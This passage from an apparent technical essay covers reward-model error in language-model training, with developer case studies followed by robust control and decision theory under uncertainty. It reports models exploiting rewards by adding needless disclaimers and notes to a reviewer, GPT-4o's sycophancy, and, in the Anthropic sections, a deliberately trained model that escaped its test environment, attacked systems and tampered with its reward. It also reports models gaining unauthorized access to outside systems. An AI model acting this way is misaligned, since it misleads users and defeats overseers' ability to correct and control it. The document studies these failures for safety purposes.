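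Like disagreement in an ensemble, the gap does not detect errors that both models share. Both models learned from the same pool of crowdworkers, and Bai and colleagues warn that the models' failures may be correlated.

They give an example of an error that both halves could easily share. The reward models scored two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. One was an admission of not knowing, with a suggestion to search the web. The other was fluent and detailed but gave the total number of electors as 270 instead of 538. The models scored the wrong answer much higher. An Anthropic researcher had written that answer by hand, and it was probably unlike anything in the training data.

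When crowdworkers compared versions of a policy, they preferred the later ones, but by less than the reward models' scores implied, even though those scores had been well calibrated on ordinary test data. The final reward model's accuracy also fell as the policies improved. It was 74% on answers from the initial models, 70% on answers selected by an earlier reward model, and 67% on answers from policies trained with reinforcement learning.

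Anthropic collected comparisons of its newest policies' outputs and retrained the reward model roughly every week. In a controlled experiment with two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each, crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model was trained partly on comparisons of these newer outputs. This method corrects errors after a round of optimization has exposed them, so it can't help a developer who has to get the first round right.

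A split-data test would probably also have missed another problem at Anthropic, where some early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two answers, which taught the reward model what to avoid but little about what a thoughtful reply looks like. Both halves of the data would have had that gap. A different warning sign was that the policy's harmlessness scores were at the upper end of the range in the comparison data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from.

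### DeepSeek's 400 steps

The Chinese company DeepSeek avoided reward models where it had an alternative. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a language model on mathematics, coding and logic problems with rule-based rewards. A program compared the final answer with the known solution or ran the code against test cases, and another rule checked the format. A first version, R1-Zero, trained on these rewards alone for 10,400 steps, and its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

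DeepSeek gives two reasons in the paper for not using neural reward models on these problems. It had observed that they were susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining them would have taken a lot of compute and complicated the process. Neither reason involves a calculated bound on the error. DeepSeek declined to optimize hard against a reward whose error it couldn't limit when it had a rule-based reward whose failures were easier to understand. Rule-based rewards can fail too, as they did when coding models cheated in the experiments by Deng and colleagues.

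DeepSeek used reward models for general requests because no simple rule can judge whether a piece of writing is good. It trained its helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers that another language model had judged. It removed two known sources of bias by randomizing the order of the answers and keeping the preferred and rejected answers similar in length.

Even so, DeepSeek used these reward models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that longer training with them may lead to reward hacking, and a plot in its appendix shows the helpfulness reward rising while performance on programming contests falls. DeepSeek therefore seems to have set the limit after seeing a run go wrong. Contest performance is also a narrow gold standard. It can reveal that training has damaged a model's reasoning, but a model could become much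 more flattering without getting worse at programming.

### The GPT-4o update

That kind of failure reached the public a few months later. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described the training and tests in more detail.

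OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

As a made-up example, suppose the original reward scores a flattering answer one point below an equally informative plain one, and two added signals each shift the difference by 0.6 points in favor of flattery. The plain answer still leads by 0.4 points with either signal alone, but with both, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 and training starts to make flattery more common. Estimating each signal's error separately would not reveal this unless the developer also added the signals up.

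OpenAI ran several checks on the finished model before releasing it.

| Check | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests on fixed datasets | Generally good | No release test tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Users may like flattery |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model felt slightly off | Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy |

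The user trial was the check least independent of the reward. OpenAI's usual measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to the reward. If users rate flattering answers higher, as they did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the same bias raises both the reward and the test result.

OpenAI released the update because the user trial was positive, despite the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. Two days after the release was complete, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

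Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the measured results look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to consider letting volunteers try models early. The sycophancy tests should catch a repeat of this failure, but giving more weight to testers' impressions is probably more useful for catching failures that nobody has thought to test for.

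All of these checks examine a model after training. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so it could in principle have sampled flattering and plain answers from the starting policy and compared their scores under the combined reward. Its accounts include no such comparison.

### Goblins

Another flaw at OpenAI would have been much harder to anticipate. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had started to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when complaints that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar led it to check for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, but this didn't seem especially alarming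 at the time.

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced it to an optional "Nerdy" personality. Responses using that personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as other responses. OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined.

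This is essentially the comparison of average scores that Luo and colleagues ran on their robots before training. OpenAI could also have run it before training only if someone had thought to search for goblins.

Creature mentions also increased on prompts without the Nerdy personality, where the reward did not apply, by nearly the same proportion as on prompts with it. OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's outputs as training examples can reinforce such habits. The company removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training, and its outputs showed the same habit. Estimating the reward's error on Nerdy prompts alone would therefore have understated the error's effects.

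### Three discarded days of training

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic caught a reward flaw during training and discarded three days of reinforcement learning for its model Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model kept exploiting a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. It had also begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that didn't mention one. Anthropic returned to a version from before the model had learned this behavior and changed the training environments (the tasks and their scoring).

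Anthropic doesn't say whether a learned model supplied the honesty reward, but the failure would look the same either way. The failure is roughly the reverse of the bias Fein and colleagues found in public reward models, which scored correct answers lower when they began with a hedge.

By spring, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. That figure includes broken tasks and configuration mistakes, so it isn't an estimate of how many rewards a model could exploit. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer. OpenAI similarly overruled testers who had noticed something wrong with GPT-4o, so better detection would not have been enough in either case.

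To see what such flaws can lead to, Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. The same model misbehaved less before this training. The experiment suggests that a reward error can cause harm well beyond the task where it occurs, but because all 80 environments were flawed, it doesn't show what a small share of them would do in an ordinary training run.

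The issue became more pressing in the summer of 2026, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems. Fortune (2026) reported that each company had named its own reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem.

### What developers choose to publish

These accounts are good evidence that particular flaws existed and that particular checks missed them, since a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing mistake. Companies' explanations of the causes are weaker evidence, because outsiders usually can't examine the rewards or repeat the training. For example, Anthropic suspects that its work on environments prevented more severe incidents, but it has no comparable production run without that work.

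The accounts can't show how common reward flaws are, because a developer that found twenty and published two would leave the same public record as one that found only two and published both. Flaws that users can see are also more likely to become public. Millions of people could notice ChatGPT's flattery or its references to goblins, but nobody outside Anthropic would have known about the three discarded days of training if the company had not disclosed them.

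These reports also don't show how reliable the checks usually are. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but it described the test results in detail only for the one it withdrew. If the same tests looked just as good before every successful update, they would still be poor at detecting sycophancy, but they might be useful for other problems. Judging that would require results from the other updates too.

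Developers also decide how much detail to report. The programmer Simon Willison criticized OpenAI's first account of the GPT-4o episode as "relatively thin" and later welcomed the second as much more thorough (Willison, 2025). The first account didn't mention that OpenAI had added thumbs ratings as a new reward signal, a fact that is especially useful to anyone trying to avoid the same mistake.

Anthropic now also publishes periodic risk reports. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), credits the company with voluntarily disclosing a lot of new information, some of it alarming. His favorable view depends on the presumption that the company isn't silently leaving out the worst.

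In a later assessment of the unauthorized access, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It also said it was setting clear criteria for what it will report about its models' behavior, and when. If those criteria required it to publish every reward flaw above a stated severity, outsiders could treat the absence of a report as some evidence that Anthropic had found no such flaw, but they still couldn't tell whether it had looked hard enough.

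## How robust control handles unknown model error

Control engineers have long faced a similar problem. A controller is a device or program that measures what a machine is doing and adjusts its inputs, as an autopilot does with an aircraft. Engineers usually design the controller using a mathematical model that never matches the machine exactly, then connect it to the real machine. In robust control, they look for a controller that works on every machine within a stated distance of the model. This gives firm guarantees without assigning probabilities to the possible errors, but someone has to specify the distance.

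### Optimal controllers without a safety margin

In the 1970s, the leading theory of controller design was linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. It takes a linear model with normally distributed noise and computes the controller with the lowest average cost. *Editorial* (Safonov and Fan, 1997), a short history of the field, recounts some early disappointments, including a classified study in which an LQG controller made a simulated Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas. The theory allowed for noise but otherwise treated the model as correct.

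A controller's gain margin is how much more or less strongly the real machine can respond than the model predicts before the control loop becomes unstable and small disturbances grow. If the controller can measure the machine's complete state, the optimal design tolerates a response up to 50% weaker or any amount stronger. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that the optimal design has no guaranteed margin when the controller has to estimate the state from noisy measurements.

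The proof is an example with two state variables. Let q be the weight the designer puts on performance and σ the strength of the noise acting on the machine. The loop becomes unstable if the machine's response exceeds the model's by more than a fraction 1/(df), where

f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

The limit is 5.6% when q and σ both equal 1, and 0.09% when both equal 1,000. Demanding better performance on the model therefore leaves less room for error in the model. Doyle adds that engineers had often thought a larger q or σ would make a controller less sensitive.

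### The norm-bounded error model

Robust control starts by writing the real machine P as the nominal model P₀ with an unknown relative error:

P = P₀ · (1 + W·Δ), with |Δ| ≤ 1

Engineers describe each part by its effect on a sine wave at each frequency. W is the error bound, which might be 2% for slow signals and 200% for fast ones. Δ is the unknown part, which can have any size up to 1 and shift the timing of the wave by any amount, though the standard version requires Δ itself to be stable.

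Let L₀ be the model's response multiplied by the controller's. This is the factor by which a signal changes in one trip around the loop. On the real machine, the factor is L₀(1 + W·Δ). The controller subtracts the returning signal, so the danger point is a factor of −1, where the signal comes back at full strength and in step with the original. One plus the factor must therefore never be zero. It splits into two parts:

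1 + L₀(1 + W·Δ) = (1 + L₀) · (1 + T·W·Δ), where T = L₀ / (1 + L₀)

The first part isn't zero if the controller works on the model. The second can't be zero if

|W·T| < 1 at every frequency

This is a case of the small-gain theorem, by which a loop is stable if every signal shrinks on its way around. Doyle (1996) explains in *Robust and optimal control* that the small-gain methods of the 1960s gave only a sufficient condition for stability, and that robust control researchers showed it is also necessary for a particular uncertainty set. If |W·T| reaches 1 at any frequency, some allowed Δ makes the loop unstable.

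Suppose the model could be wrong by 50% at 10 radians per second, so that W = 0.5 there, and L₀ is −0.6. Then T is −0.6/0.4 = −1.5 and |W·T| is 0.75, which is below 1, so the loop passes at this frequency. In the worst case, the machine responds 50% more strongly than expected, and a signal returns at 90% of its original strength, so it still dies out.

If L₀ is −0.8 instead, |W·T| is 2. A machine that responds 50% more strongly returns the signal at 120%, so the signal grows with every trip. The engineer has to turn the controller down at this frequency, which makes it slower or less precise.

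An engineer can also use the condition to calculate how much error the loop tolerates, without knowing the actual error. With L₀ = −0.6, the loop tolerates any error below 1/1.5, or 67%.

### Several errors at once

A machine may have several separate errors, such as an uncertain mass and a slow sensor. Treating them as one large error can make the test far too strict. Suppose signals from the first error reach the second amplified tenfold, and signals from the second reach the first at a hundredth of their size. A full trip around the loop multiplies a signal by 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 and by the sizes of both errors. The loop is stable if the total multiplier stays below 1, so each error can be as large as about 3.2. A test that treats the two as one error also allows for the amplified signal being fed straight back to its source, so it guarantees stability only for errors up to 0.1.

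The structured singular value, μ, is the reciprocal of the size of the smallest error with the given structure that makes the loop unstable. Here it is about 0.32, compared with 10 for the unstructured test. *Structured Uncertainty in Control System Design* (Doyle, 1985) makes μ central to control design with several errors.

Checking the errors one at a time can miss problems that arise only when they occur together. In this example, either error alone is harmless at any size, because the signal can't complete the loop without the other. OpenAI ran into a similar problem with the GPT-4o update, whose changes had each looked beneficial on their own.

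### Bounds from physical knowledge

The guarantee depends on how well W bounds the error. Some of the best bounds come from knowing what causes the error. If an amplifier's gain lies between 1 and 3, an engineer can use a nominal gain of 2 and an error bound of 50%. If the model leaves out a delay of at most 0.1 seconds, the relative error is at most 10% at 1 radian per second and 96% at 10, and it never exceeds 200% at any frequency. These limits hold even at frequencies nobody has tested.

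In *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese explain that models are usually accurate for slow signals and less accurate for fast ones, partly because engineers leave out effects that are awkward to model. Almost all physical systems respond less as frequency rises, which limits the absolute error even where the model is poor.

A motor that moves a flexible beam illustrates the method. The nominal model treats the beam as rigid, and on that model the first controller moves the beam to a new position in a fraction of a second. The same controller is unstable on a more detailed model that includes bending. The rigid model's error is less than 2% at 0.5 radians per second but about 1,500% at 5.3 radians per second, near the beam's natural frequency.

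The paper then sets W high enough to cover the bending and chooses a controller that satisfies the robust stability condition but is 1,000 times slower than the first. This exaggerates how much speed is lost to robustness, since a controller of the same form that is only about 45 times slower would also satisfy the condition. Even so, this design always loses a lot of speed.

### Bounds from experiments

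An engineer can also measure the error, usually by feeding in sine waves at many frequencies, repeating the tests, fitting a nominal model, and making W large enough to cover every deviation. But Smith and Doyle (1992) point out in *Model Validation* that engineers have no theory for choosing the bound systematically. A deviation may come from noise or from model error, and engineers can't tell which from the measurements alone.

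Suppose the model predicts an output of 10 and the instrument reads 12. The machine may respond 20% more strongly than the model, or noise may have added 2. Doubling the input can help distinguish these cases, because the reading would be 24 in the first and, if the noise stays the same, 22 in the second. This matters because a mismatch between the machine's response and the model's can make a stable linear loop unstable, while added noise can't. In practice, engineers run many experiments to tell the two apart.

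Smith and Doyle therefore start from proposed bounds on the model error and noise, and check whether any error and noise within those bounds could have produced the data exactly. For a large class of models, a computer can check this by solving a quadratic optimization problem. *A Time-Domain Approach to Model Validation* (Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues, 1994) develops the test for signals recorded over time instead of frequency by frequency.

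Suppose the model predicts 10, the proposed error bound is 10%, and noise can add or subtract at most 1. These bounds can account for any reading from 8 to 12. A reading of 13 refutes them. A reading of 11.5 is consistent with them, but a 25% error partly cancelled by noise could also produce it. Even a noiseless measurement would reveal the error only for that input under those conditions.

This is why Smith and Doyle write that "it is never possible to validate a model, only to invalidate it." Their earlier conference paper was more accurately titled *Model Invalidation* (1989). Passing many tests gives some confidence in a bound, but the next experiment may still refute it. An engineer who moved the beam only slowly could collect any amount of data consistent with a 5% error bound, but the fast controller would act at frequencies where the error is hundreds of times larger than in the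 tests. As with a reward model, whether the tests cover enough depends on what the optimized system goes on to do.

Smith and Doyle also suggest running the test continuously while a machine operates. If the errors needed to explain the new data keep growing, the machine is probably deteriorating.

### What happens when the bound is missing

Adaptive controllers may still need an advance error bound, even though they adjust their own settings as they run. By 1980, researchers had proved several of them stable, but the proofs assumed exact knowledge of how quickly the machine's response falls off at high frequencies. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) simulated what happens when that assumption is slightly wrong.

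The controller's model of the simulated machine had one simple lag and left out a faster component. The omitted component changed the machine's response by 13% at 1 radian per second and by 113% at 16.1. The loop became unstable when the command contained a wave at 16.1 radians per second, but not when it contained a slightly stronger wave at 8.

Persistent disturbances were a worse problem. The controller adjusted its settings in proportion to the remaining error multiplied by the measured signals. With a constant command and a small disturbance at 8 radians per second, the output appeared to settle into a steady oscillation. But the controller could never fully remove the error, so one setting drifted for hundreds of seconds until the loop became unstable. A constant disturbance eventually had the same effect.

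A smaller disturbance only postpones the failure. The time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance, so a disturbance a tenth as large takes 100 times as long to cause it. A short trial would have shown no problem, much as Rentschler and Roberts saw high accuracy for a long time before their policy collapsed.

Rohrs and colleagues limit their conclusion to the algorithms as published and acknowledge that sufficiently informative commands may overcome some of the problems. In a commentary printed with the paper, the control theorist Karl Åström notes that several practical systems add test signals or stop adapting when the incoming data is uninformative. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues later solved the problem for linear systems whose full state the controller can measure. Their method restricts how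 far the settings can move.

### Robust Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities that each action leads to each next state. Planners usually estimate these probabilities from past data and then compute the best policy as if the estimates were exact. Iyengar (2002) warns in *Robust dynamic programming* that the resulting policy can be quite sensitive to errors in the estimates.

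Iyengar replaces each estimated distribution with a set of distributions, 𝒫(s, a), for taking action a in state s. The value of a policy is its lowest expected reward over everything in the sets, and the planner chooses the policy for which this is highest. The planner can work backwards from the final step:

V(s) = max over a of [ min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · (r(s, a, s′) + V(s′)) ]

V(s) is the guaranteed value from state s onward, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

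Suppose a safe action always earns 5.5 points, while a risky one earns 10 points if it succeeds and nothing otherwise. The risky action succeeded in 60 of 100 past trials, so its estimated value is 6, and an ordinary planner chooses it. A robust planner uses the low end of the 95% interval for the success rate, which runs from about 50% to 70%. This gives the risky action a value of only about 5.0, so the robust planner chooses the safe one. If the risky action had succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials, the low end would be about 57%, giving a value of about 5.7, and both planners would choose the risky action.

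The backward calculation assumes rectangularity, meaning that the worst-case probabilities in one state don't restrict those in another. This assumption can make the result too pessimistic. If a coin's chance of heads is somewhere between 40% and 60%, the method can use 40% for one toss and 60% for the next, whichever is worse each time, although a real coin has the same chance of heads on every toss.

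These sets can come directly from statistics, unlike a frequency-by-frequency error bound. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) uses an observed history to build a confidence region that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability. El Ghaoui and Nilim (2005) use sets based on likelihood or entropy, which add little to the computation needed to find a policy. But the data has to come from the process in which the policy will be used, and if an action has never been tried in some state, every distribution remains possible there.

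Iyengar treats the rewards as known and the state transitions as uncertain. When a chatbot gives a single answer, no further state follows, so all the uncertainty is in the reward and the uncertainty set has to contain reward functions. If the true reward of each answer y lies within e(y) of its score r(y), the robust choice is the answer with the highest r(y) − e(y). This rule is called pessimism, and some methods based on ensembles or confidence intervals also use it.

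A uniform error bound subtracts the same amount from every score and leaves the choice unchanged. In the ten-answer example, robust selection would work if the developer allowed an error of 1 for the nine good answers and 10 for the worthless one. The best good answer would then have a lower bound of 8, and the worthless one 0. But the developer would need a reason to distrust the worthless answer in particular.

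### How far the comparison holds

An engineer who knows the longest possible delay in a system can bound the model's error at untested frequencies. No comparable physical limit ties a reward model's score to the true reward on text that nobody has labelled. Keeping the policy close to its starting point is somewhat like keeping a controller away from high frequencies, but it guarantees little if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

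The optimizer also makes the worst case more likely. A beam's stiffness doesn't depend on which controller the engineer picks, so the worst allowed error may be unlikely. A reward model's errors are fixed too, but optimization moves the policy toward outputs where they are large. Control has some of this problem as well, since LQG controllers become more fragile when designers demand more performance. A robust guarantee still holds under optimization, but only if the true reward lies in the uncertainty set. An error bound that covers 99.9% of the starting policy's outputs doesn't ensure that it does.

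Calculating the tolerable error first carries over to reward models. In the earlier Gaussian example, best-of-64 raised the score by 2.62 points. Dividing this by √31.25, the square root of the chi-squared limit, shows that the bound guarantees an improvement only if the error's standard deviation is below 0.47. The actual standard deviation was 0.5, slightly too high for the guarantee to hold. A developer could calculate this threshold from scores alone, then use gold labels to try to refute the claim that the error is below it.

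The biggest difference is in the feedback, because a controller measures the real output and corrects it. Suppose a controller has a loop factor of 100, so that the output reaches 100/101, or 99.0%, of the commanded value. If the machine responds only half as strongly as expected, the output still reaches 50/51, or 98.0%. Feedback has reduced a 50% error in the machine to about 1% in the result. According to Doyle's 1996 paper, robustness has always been the point of feedback.

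In RLHF, training measures the reward model's score, so the reward model acts more like the sensor than the machine being controlled. If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and its thermometer reads 3 degrees low, it heats the room to 23, and a stronger controller only holds the room closer to 23. Correcting the error requires a second thermometer. Gold labels on new outputs can provide that second measurement during training, as they did at Anthropic, but not before training starts.

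## Decisions under Knightian uncertainty

Robust control protects against every error in a set, however unlikely. Economists and statisticians have studied the more general problem of choosing when nobody can credibly say how likely the errors are. Their decision rules differ in how much weight they give the worst case, and researchers have adapted some of these rules to learned rewards.

### Knight's distinction and Ellsberg's urn

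In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. A casino faces risk on each spin of a roulette wheel. A developer about to optimize hard against a new reward model faces something closer to Knightian uncertainty, because there is no long record of how often similar models fail.

Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, divide Knightian uncertainty into ambiguity and misspecification. Ambiguity means not knowing how much weight to give each of several models, as when the members of an ensemble disagree. Misspecification means the models' probabilities are flawed in some unknown way, as when every member of the ensemble shares the same error. Their paper *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* treats the two as separate reasons for caution.

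Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment shows why uncertainty may need its own rules. Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad* uses a version with an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are black, and the other 60 are red or yellow in an unknown mix. A player draws one ball and can bet on its color.

| Bet | Black | Red | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10 |
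| D | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Many people prefer bet A to bet B and bet D to bet C. A wins with probability exactly one third and D with exactly two thirds, while the chances of winning B and C depend on the unknown mix.

No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring A to B implies that black is more likely than red, but preferring D to C implies that red or yellow is more likely than black or yellow, and so that red is more likely than black. Ordinary risk aversion can't explain the choices either, since every bet pays 10 or nothing. The choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, under which an outcome that pays the same for both options shouldn't affect the choice between them. Yellow pays the same under A and B, and the same under C and D.

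### Four rules and two policies

Suppose a developer must choose between optimizing gently and optimizing hard. The average true reward depends on whether the reward model has a serious flaw.

| Policy | No serious flaw | Serious flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Gently optimized | 5 | 4 |
| Heavily optimized | 10 | 0 |

With a 20% chance of a flaw, the expected true reward is 4.8 for the gentle policy and 8 for the heavy one. A developer who trusts the 20% estimate would choose the heavy policy.

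Maxmin expected utility, which Gilboa and Schmeidler put on an axiomatic footing in 1989, replaces the single probability with a set 𝒫. Writing U for the average true reward, the value of a policy is

min over p in 𝒫 of E_p[U]

Suppose the developer knows only that the chance of a flaw is between 10% and 60%. Both policies do worst at 60%, where the gentle policy has an expected value of 4.4 and the heavy one 4.0, so maxmin favors the gentle policy. Maxmin also explains the common preference for A over B and D over C in Ellsberg's bets. If the probability of red can be anything from zero to two thirds, the minimum expected payoff is 3.3 for A and zero for B, and 6.7 for D and 3.3 for C. Taking the minimum over an ensemble applies the same rule to a set of reward functions, one per member, and robust control applies it to norm-bounded errors.

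Multiplier preferences, which Hansen and Sargent adapted from control theory, start from a baseline p and let an imaginary opponent choose a worse distribution q. The opponent pays for departing from the baseline:

min over q of { E_q[U] + ξ · KL(q from p) } = −ξ · log E_p[e^(−U/ξ)]

The right side is the formula that Hahami and colleagues applied to an ensemble's scores, with scenarios in place of ensemble members and ξ in place of β. It again approaches the average when ξ is large and the worst case when ξ is near zero. The opponent multiplies each scenario's probability by e^(−U/ξ), which shifts probability toward low rewards, as KL-penalized training shifts it toward high scores. With a 20% baseline and ξ = 5, the heavy policy is worth 5.9 and the gentle one 4.8. With ξ = 2, the heavy policy is worth only 3.2, because the opponent raises the chance of a flaw from 20% to 97%.

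Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed smooth ambiguity preferences in 2005. Their rule computes each policy's expected reward under every model m and averages the results after applying a concave function φ:

φ⁻¹( Σ π(m) · φ(E_m[U]) )

Here π(m) is the weight on model m. Because φ is concave, a bad result under one model counts for more than an equally large gain under another. With φ(u) = √u and a 20% weight on the flaw, the heavy policy is worth 6.4 and the gentle one 4.8. Hansen and Sargent point out that the exponential formula is the special case φ(u) = −e^(−u/ξ).

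Minimax regret, which Savage discussed in 1951, needs no probabilities. For each scenario, it measures how far a policy falls short of the best one available, then chooses the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest:

min over policies of [ max over m of (best U under m − U under m) ]

The gentle policy falls short by 5 if there is no flaw, and the heavy policy by 4 if there is one, so the rule picks the heavy policy.

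| Rule | Gentle | Heavy | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, 20% chance of a flaw | 4.8 | 8.0 | Heavy |
| Maxmin, 10% to 60% | 4.4 | 4.0 | Gentle |
| Multiplier, ξ = 5 | 4.8 | 5.9 | Heavy |
| Multiplier, ξ = 2 | 4.8 | 3.2 | Gentle |
| Smooth ambiguity, φ(u) = √u | 4.8 | 6.4 | Heavy |
| Minimax regret (largest shortfall) | 5 | 4 | Heavy |

The settings matter at least as much as the rule. Maxmin switches to the heavy policy if the upper limit on the chance of a flaw drops below 56%, and the multiplier rule does so once ξ exceeds about 3.35. Minimax regret has no such setting, but its choice depends on which other policies are available. Suppose the developer could also use a policy that earns 1 without a flaw and 7 with one. Its largest shortfall is 9, so the rule rejects it. But adding it raises the heavy policy's largest shortfall from 4 to 7, so the rule switches from the heavy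 policy to the gentle one.

### Setting the size of the set

To avoid choosing ξ by taste alone, Hansen and Sargent consider only alternatives that the available data could easily fail to distinguish from the baseline.

The detection error probability measures how hard it is to tell the baseline model from the alternative using T observations. It is the average of a likelihood-ratio test's two error rates, one when the baseline generated the data and one when the alternative did. The probability is 50% when the data can't distinguish the models and near zero when the difference is obvious.

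Suppose the observations are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the alternative shifts their mean by w. The test chooses whichever mean is closer to the sample average, so it goes wrong when the average strays by more than w/2 in the direction of the other mean. The standard error is 1/√T, which gives the formula in QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, a lecture on asset pricing:

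detection error probability = Φ(−w√T / 2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For T = 100 and an error probability of 10%, w is 2 × 1.28/10, or about 0.26. A decision maker who uses this standard therefore guards against any shift of up to 0.26 standard deviations. If a reward model's errors on 100 labelled outputs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the true average error could be half a point higher than the baseline.

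The 10% standard is a convention, and a 5% standard would widen the limit to 0.33. An error probability is still easier to interpret than ξ, whose meaning changes from one model to another. In QuantEcon's asset-pricing example, a 10% error probability corresponds to a risk-aversion parameter of 34 under one model of consumption growth and 168 under another. Okubo's *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions* describes a simple way to compute the exact probability for models with normal errors.

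The 0.26 limit depends on the assumption that the error shifts every observation by the same amount, so that each label carries information about the shift. But such a shift doesn't change which output scores highest.

The dangerous errors are confined to a few outputs. Suppose the alternative is that the reward model overrates one output in 100,000 by ten points. A sample of 100 has a 0.1% chance of containing such an output, so the detection error probability is 49.95%, barely better than the 50% from guessing. Lowering it to 10% would take about 161,000 labels. If the starting policy practically never produces the output, no feasible number of labels would help, and the data can't rule out an error of any size there. A set built from detection error probabilities must then either include all such errors or exclude them by assumption. Hansen and Sargent observe more generally that plentiful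 data is often uninformative about some of what matters for a decision.

### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian would use a single probability, such as the 20% chance of a flaw, and update it as evidence arrives. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that abandoning this approach leads to behavior most economists would call irrational. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), an earlier version of their paper, works through the examples.

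In the urn example, if yellow pays 10 whatever the player does, the only decision is whether to add black or red. Under the maxmin rule, the player plans to add red, which makes bet D. The player then learns that the ball isn't yellow. If the player updates every probability in the set, the chance of black lies between one third and 1, and the chance of red between zero and two thirds. Black now has the better worst case, so the player switches to black, which makes bet C.

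This is dynamic inconsistency, in which the player abandons a plan when news arrives, even though the plan already allowed for that news. A player who doesn't foresee the switch would pay a small fee to keep red available, then choose black anyway and end up with C minus the fee, when C was available for free. A player who does foresee it might refuse to hear whether the ball is yellow, which for a developer would be like turning down free gold labels.

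Sticking to the original plan creates a different oddity, because the player's bet can then depend on an earlier payment. Suppose the player can first pay a fee to make yellow pay 10. If the fee is 3, the player pays it and later bets on red, but if it is above 3.33, the player doesn't pay and later bets on black. Once the ball turns out not to be yellow, the two situations differ only in the money already spent.

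Economics and Philosophy (2009) published the critique with several replies. Siniscalchi responds that a theory can have any two of three features: full freedom in attitudes to ambiguity, choices that depend only on what can still happen, and plans that people always carry out. He agrees that paying for a worse result is irrational, but he interprets refusing information as a trade-off between the value of the information and the value of being committed to the plan. A player who could receive the information and remain bound by the plan would have no reason to refuse it.

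The most popular approach in applications avoids the conflict by restricting the allowed attitudes to ambiguity. For maxmin, this means restricting the sets. The restriction matches rectangularity in robust Markov decision processes and is similarly pessimistic. In the urn, the player would have to combine every possible chance of yellow with every possible chance of black given that the ball isn't yellow. The set would then include anything from 10 to 90 black balls, although the player knows there are 30.

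Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, accepts part of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's critique. He argues that a rational person facing ambiguity should seek robust choices instead of avoiding ambiguity for its own sake. He holds that robust choices legitimately depend on context, so some violations of the usual consistency conditions are acceptable. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's critique does not cover minimax regret.

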